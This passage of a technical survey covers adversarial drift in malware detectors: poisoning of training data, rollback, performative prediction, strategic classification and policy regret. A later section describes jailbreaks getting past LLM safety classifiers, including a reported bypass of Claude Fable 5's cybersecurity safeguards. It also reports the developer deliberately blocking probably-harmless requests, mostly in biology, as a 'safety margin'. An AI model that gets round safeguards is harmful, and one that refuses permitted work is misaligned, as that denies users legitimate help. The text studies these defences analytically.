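| A fixed share | Random noise of limited size | Yes |
| A limited number in total | Any kind | Yes |

The first row is the most relevant to malware. If an attacker keeps shifting the data, the learner cannot tell the shift from a real change, so settings that resist the attack also hinder adaptation to real drift. The result rules out a guarantee in some learning problems, but it doesn't show that every attack of this kind succeeds. Still, malware authors constantly send files and have reasons to shift the data in a consistent direction. Protection then has to come from information outside the stream of feature vectors, such as where a file came from or what an analyst found in it.

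### Checks before files enter the training data

In a provenance check, the company records who submitted each file, when it arrived and how it got its label, then limits how much any one source can contribute. In the PA-I example above, a limit of four updates per source would prevent one source from hiding the malicious app on its own. But anyone can upload files to the sharing platforms that many companies use, and an attacker with several accounts could stay below the limit on each. Strict limits would also exclude useful files from new customers or small software companies.

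A company can also test the files themselves. For *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz altered real Windows malware and added it to the training data of a detector based on boosted decision trees. With correct labels, the detector's performance stayed stable. With the label benign, a small amount of lightly altered malware did the most harm:

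| | Before poisoning | With 2.85% poisoned files |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The AUC hardly changed, so the detector still ranked malicious files above benign ones about as well as before. Most of the lost recall seems to come from the higher threshold, and resetting the threshold would probably recover much of the loss, as it did for Raff and colleagues' macro detector.

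Dolejš and colleagues then filtered the training data, admitting a file only if three models, each using a different kind of feature, agreed. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware but also rejected 15.5% of the clean files. The heavily altered samples were not the most harmful ones, although they report that the filter also readily detected lightly altered ones. In a drifting stream, the rejected clean files would probably include many of the most informative ones, so analysts would have to review them rather than discard them.

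### Tests before release and rollback

Before releasing an update, a company can test it on files that never enter the training data and whose labels analysts have confirmed. Raff and colleagues' check on PA updates is a compact version of this test. Testing each malware family separately would reveal a loss of detection in one small family, which their check can miss. An update containing a backdoor can still pass, since the classifier behaves normally on files without the attacker's changes. The test files also become outdated, so they cannot show whether an update has damaged detection of a family that appeared last week.

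If a problem emerges after release, the company can return to an earlier version. Each PA update adds τyx to the weights, so a single update is simple to subtract. But later updates depended on the changed weights, so subtraction does not give the classifier that would have resulted without the poisoned file. To get that classifier, the company has to restore a saved copy and repeat all later updates except the suspicious ones. Repeating a month of updates at 390 apps a day would take about two and a half minutes at the 0.013 seconds per update measured for CASANDRA.

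Rollback requires a store of old files and labels, which online learning otherwise makes unnecessary. Attackers can also target this store. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that detectors which replay stored examples use them at every update, so one wrong label can do damage repeatedly. A company that keeps old files therefore has to recheck their labels from time to time, which leaves its analysts less time for new files. *MADAR* (2025) describes a risk of keeping no old files, which is that attackers can bring back old malware after a detector trained only on new samples has forgotten it.

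## When deployment changes the training data

Attackers change a detector's training data on purpose, but a deployed model can also change its future data without anyone intending harm. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask what happens when a company keeps retraining on data that its own models have influenced.

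### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe this influence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining consists of deploying the model, collecting data from D(θ), and replacing θ with the parameters that minimize average loss on those data.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that its deployment produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment produces.

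Suppose the model predicts a single number θ, and deploying it produces data with a mean of 1 + εθ. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean, so each retraining sets θ to 1 + εθ. Starting from zero, the predictions are:

| Retrainings | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions converge to 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With ε = 1.2, the stable point is −5, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

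Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data distribution by at most ε. The loss must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data, and it must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere. Retraining then converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For squared error β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. The hinge loss used in passive-aggressive learning meets neither requirement, because it has a kink and a flat stretch. If the loss does not curve upwards, retraining can alternate forever even when ε is tiny.

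A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In a version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model gives a coin a 0.5 + θ chance of landing heads, and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and predicts 75%, which is the true chance. Its average squared error is 0.1875, all from the randomness of the coin. With θ = 1/3, the model predicts 83% and the true chance is only 77%, yet the error falls to 0.183 because the coin has become more predictable. Ordinary retraining would replace this better model, because a prediction of 77% has a lower error on the data it produces. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. But under Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model.

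### When the response is abrupt

Malware authors may break the assumption that small changes in the model cause small changes in the data. Suppose an author can steal data by two equally profitable methods and always uses the one that the current detector catches less often. A slight change in the detector's weights can make the other method safer, and all the author's files then switch to it at once, a jump that no fixed ε limits.

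Perdomo and colleagues show the consequence with an example in which retraining has no stable point. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. When retrained on the latest outcome each time, the model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is always wrong by 1.

Keeping the old data helps. If the model instead predicts the average of all past outcomes, its predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. They settle near ½, and the squared error falls from 1 to about ¼. A malware detector trained on files from both methods might do even better, because one classifier can often recognise both.

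Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, analyze what happens when one of the models an online learner produces over T rounds is chosen at random and deployed. They prove that, on the data this random mixture produces, no fixed model would have an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than the learner's regret divided by T. The result holds however people respond, and it covers gradient descent. It gives no such assurance for plain PA, whose bounds multiply the comparator's loss by a constant.

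But a stable detector can still be useless. When malware authors achieve data nullification by imitating benign software, even the most accurate classifier catches no malware. If the imitation has no downside for them, they have no reason to stop, so the detector is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is doubtful for malware, because malware writers who have learned to evade a detector can evade it immediately if it is deployed again. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far.

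### Planning for the response

A defender can also choose a classifier by predicting how people will respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can change an input, at a cost, before it is classified. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to match the true class of the original input.

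Their example is a school that selects students by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school but which parents can easily increase. Suppose the school wants students from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. If admission is worth the cost of 39 extra books but not 40, the school should require 140. A family with 101 books will buy the 39 it needs, but a family with 100 would need 40 and will not buy them. The school then selects the right students, but many qualified families have had to buy books.

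A malware detector could likewise lower its alarm threshold by the amount that a malware writer can easily take off a file's score. But most developers of harmless software do not adjust their programs to suit a detector, so some of those programs would then cause false alarms.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for simple costs, such as the price of books. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. Their method beat a standard SVM on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

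They also argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where people have to estimate a secret classifier from examples.

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies a similar leader-follower game to spam. The email provider leads by choosing a filter. The senders follow by changing their messages, with a larger penalty for larger changes. In one version, senders want the lowest possible spam score, and their best response lowers every message's score by the same amount, κ. The filter therefore has to give spam a score of at least 1 + κ in training to keep a margin of 1 after the senders respond. Legitimate mail needs a score of only −(1 − κ) or less, because its senders lower their scores too. With κ =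 0.4, the two limits are 1.4 and −0.6. κ grows with the squared length of the weight vector, so senders make larger changes when the filter has larger weights.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 early emails from each of four collections and tested them on later ones, in one case over seven years. A version with a different cost for the senders did significantly better than an SVM in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It also won 48 comparisons and lost 9 against a filter that assumed senders wanted only to cause the provider as much loss as possible. That assumption makes a filter too pessimistic, because spammers want to make money.

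The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and Brückner and Scheffer did not compare their filters with a regularly retrained filter. The spammers in the data had also never faced any of these filters. Still, the results suggest that allowing for the general direction of change helps when training data are scarce.

Applying the method to malware would require a realistic estimate of how much effort a malware author needs to change each feature. Brückner and Scheffer estimate effort by the squared distance between the old and new feature vectors, which is a poor measure for malware because some features are much easier to change than others. A detector trained with a poor estimate would be protected against changes to the wrong features.

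### Policy regret

Ordinary regret compares a learner with another rule on the same sequence of files. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning when an opponent adapts, because the opponent would have sent different files if the company had used the other rule. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed the other rule from the start and the opponent had responded to that rule.

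Suppose a company can deploy detector A or detector B. Malware authors respond to A by packing their programs, which also hides much of the behaviour that B looks for. They do not respond to B, whose features are harder to change. The share of malware that each detector misses then depends on which one was in use the month before:

| In use the month before | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
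| B | 10% | 20% |

A's miss rate is 10 percentage points lower than B's on any given month's files, so a company that uses A and silently tests B on the same files will always prefer A. If the first month's malware is still unpacked, using A for a year means missing 10% of malware in that month and 70% in each of the others, an average of 65%. Using B throughout would have missed 20%. The ordinary regret of using A is zero, but its policy regret averages 45 percentage points a month. Tests on recorded malware have the same weakness, because the files can't show how attackers would have responded to a different detector.

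*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It does not in this example, because always using B has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 10 points a month.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent who looks only at the learner's first choice and, if it was wrong, causes the maximum loss from then on. A company might be in a similar position if it released its detector's full design and cannot take it back.

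A guarantee is possible if the opponent responds only to the learner's most recent choices. The learner then has to keep each choice for longer than the opponent's memory, so that most of the loss it measures reflects the response to that choice. This slows learning, so if ordinary regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, policy regret grows with T to the power of ⅔. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, ordinary regret would be 1,000 and policy regret 10,000.

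For malware, this conflicts with the advice to update quickly. If malware authors take two weeks to respond to a detector, a company has to use each design for more than two weeks to learn how well it holds up. Trying ten designs would take more than 20 weeks, and other kinds of drift would affect the results in the meantime. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) also has the learner deploy one classifier after another and observe the responses. It measures the learner's performance by "Stackelberg regret", which likewise accounts for how people would have responded to a different classifier.

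### Screening requests to language models

Developers of large language models also use classifiers against attackers who adapt. These classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Attackers look for "jailbreaks", techniques that get around the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that in tests on the company's model Claude, 86% of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

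Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, explains that the developers wrote rules about what the model may help with and generated synthetic training examples from those rules. In the newer system, a linear classifier that needs little compute reads the language model's internal activations during every exchange, and more powerful classifiers examine only the exchanges it flags. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the first version.

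Attacks on a deployed model can prompt its developer to train a new classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it. By 30 June, the company had trained a new classifier, which Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

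OpenAI follows a similar cycle. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds countermeasures and tests again, while automated attacks keep searching for new jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for the later model Astra, the company also checks that the safeguards still stop jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Malware detectors need the same kind of test because old malware can return.

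All these figures come from the developers. They measure how well classifiers stopped known or simulated attacks and how often they interrupted harmless use. None of these accounts includes data on how quickly a classifier would start to miss real misuse without updates, so they offer no comparison with the decay curves for malware detectors.

### Differences from malware detection

Malware researchers often wait weeks for antivirus votes to settle. A developer that writes its own rules can produce synthetic labelled examples as soon as the rules are ready. Attackers also have less chance to poison these examples than data collected from users. But the examples cover only what the rule writers thought of, and the developer still has to discover new kinds of misuse.

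The labels also mean something different, because a program that steals passwords is malicious whoever runs it, whereas the same biology question can come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. The developer has to decide which requests to block without knowing the user's purpose, and it can revise that decision later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85% in the company's tests. The new rules allowed many questions that the old ones had forbidden. This is real drift in the sense used for data streams, since P(y given x) changed, but the developer caused it.

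Anthropic's response to the Amazon report took 18 days from the government's order, much shorter than the average of 135 days before detection in Graziano and colleagues' study of malware development. However, Anthropic received the researchers' findings, while attackers have good reason to keep their techniques secret. Attackers can also work much faster than either kind of defender. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours, roughly two a minute, though they found only one high-risk vulnerability.

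A false alarm usually does less harm here than in malware detection. When a Fable 5 classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, while a malware detector may stop a business program from running. False alarms can still far outnumber real ones. If one query in 100,000 seeks dangerous help, a system that refuses 0.05% of harmless queries will refuse about 50 of them for every harmful query it receives.

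For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted far more interruptions than that. It deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless, so that a technique that slipped slightly past the classifier would reach only this "safety margin". Like the school's demand for 140 books, the margin burdens people with legitimate purposes. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology queries. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models. That company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. By September, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. OpenAI also started with strict safeguards. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, and users can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker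 model.

Attackers learn from what a system shows them. Willison (2026), on a personal weblog, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it first hid one set of Fable 5 safeguards from users. Visible safeguards have to be robust because attackers can probe them, whereas hidden ones can target misuse more narrowly and cause fewer false alarms. The hidden model in Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect design relies on the same advantage. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible, because users should know when a safeguard affects their requests.

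Visible safeguards give attackers clear feedback, but testing them also gives the developer information about the attackers, because their attempts pass through its systems. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. By contrast, a malware author can test files against a copy of an antivirus product on an isolated computer, and its maker may never know. An attacker with many accounts could weaken the developer's advantage, but each new account takes some effort.

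### Responses without an opponent

Most people who respond to a model are not trying to defeat it. Drivers avoid a road after a forecast of heavy traffic, which can make the forecast wrong. Users of a language model may reword a harmless question after a refusal, or stop asking such questions. If the developer then relaxes the classifier behind the refusals, those questions may return, and the classifier's inputs change again without any attack.

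Such responses are often easier to handle than those of malware authors. When many people each adapt a little and for different reasons, the data probably change gradually, as Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires. Explaining the rules to ordinary users can also help both sides, whereas explaining them to attackers would help the attackers get around them. But harmless responses can still be abrupt. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating therefore jumped at the cutoff.

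*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies ways to detect this kind of drift in a data stream. A company cannot tell from an alarm that only reports a change whether its own model caused it, and the right response may depend on the cause.

OpenAI's method for forecasting a new model's behaviour shows why the cause matters. The company takes past conversations with the old model and has the new one write only the final reply. When OpenAI used this method to reproduce the old model's results, the estimated rates of forbidden content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. But the users' messages were responses to the old model. If people ask the new one for different things, the simulation won't reflect the change, and neither will ordinary regret. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in traffic can make the forecasts wrong, although it has found that the forecasts correlate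 highly with what happens after release.

A model can also change its successors' data without any response from people, if developers train new models on text that earlier ones wrote. This resembles a malware detector that trains on its own labels. Suppose a model has to learn an average, and a share s of its training data comes from the previous model while the rest is correct. Each round then multiplies the error by s. If half the data comes from the previous model, the error halves every round. At 90%, halving it takes about seven rounds, and at 100% it never shrinks. The developer can reduce the problem by recording where the data came from and adding enough from other sources, without having to anticipate anyone's response. The calculation covers only an average, though, and rare kinds of text could disappear from the data even if the average stayed correct.
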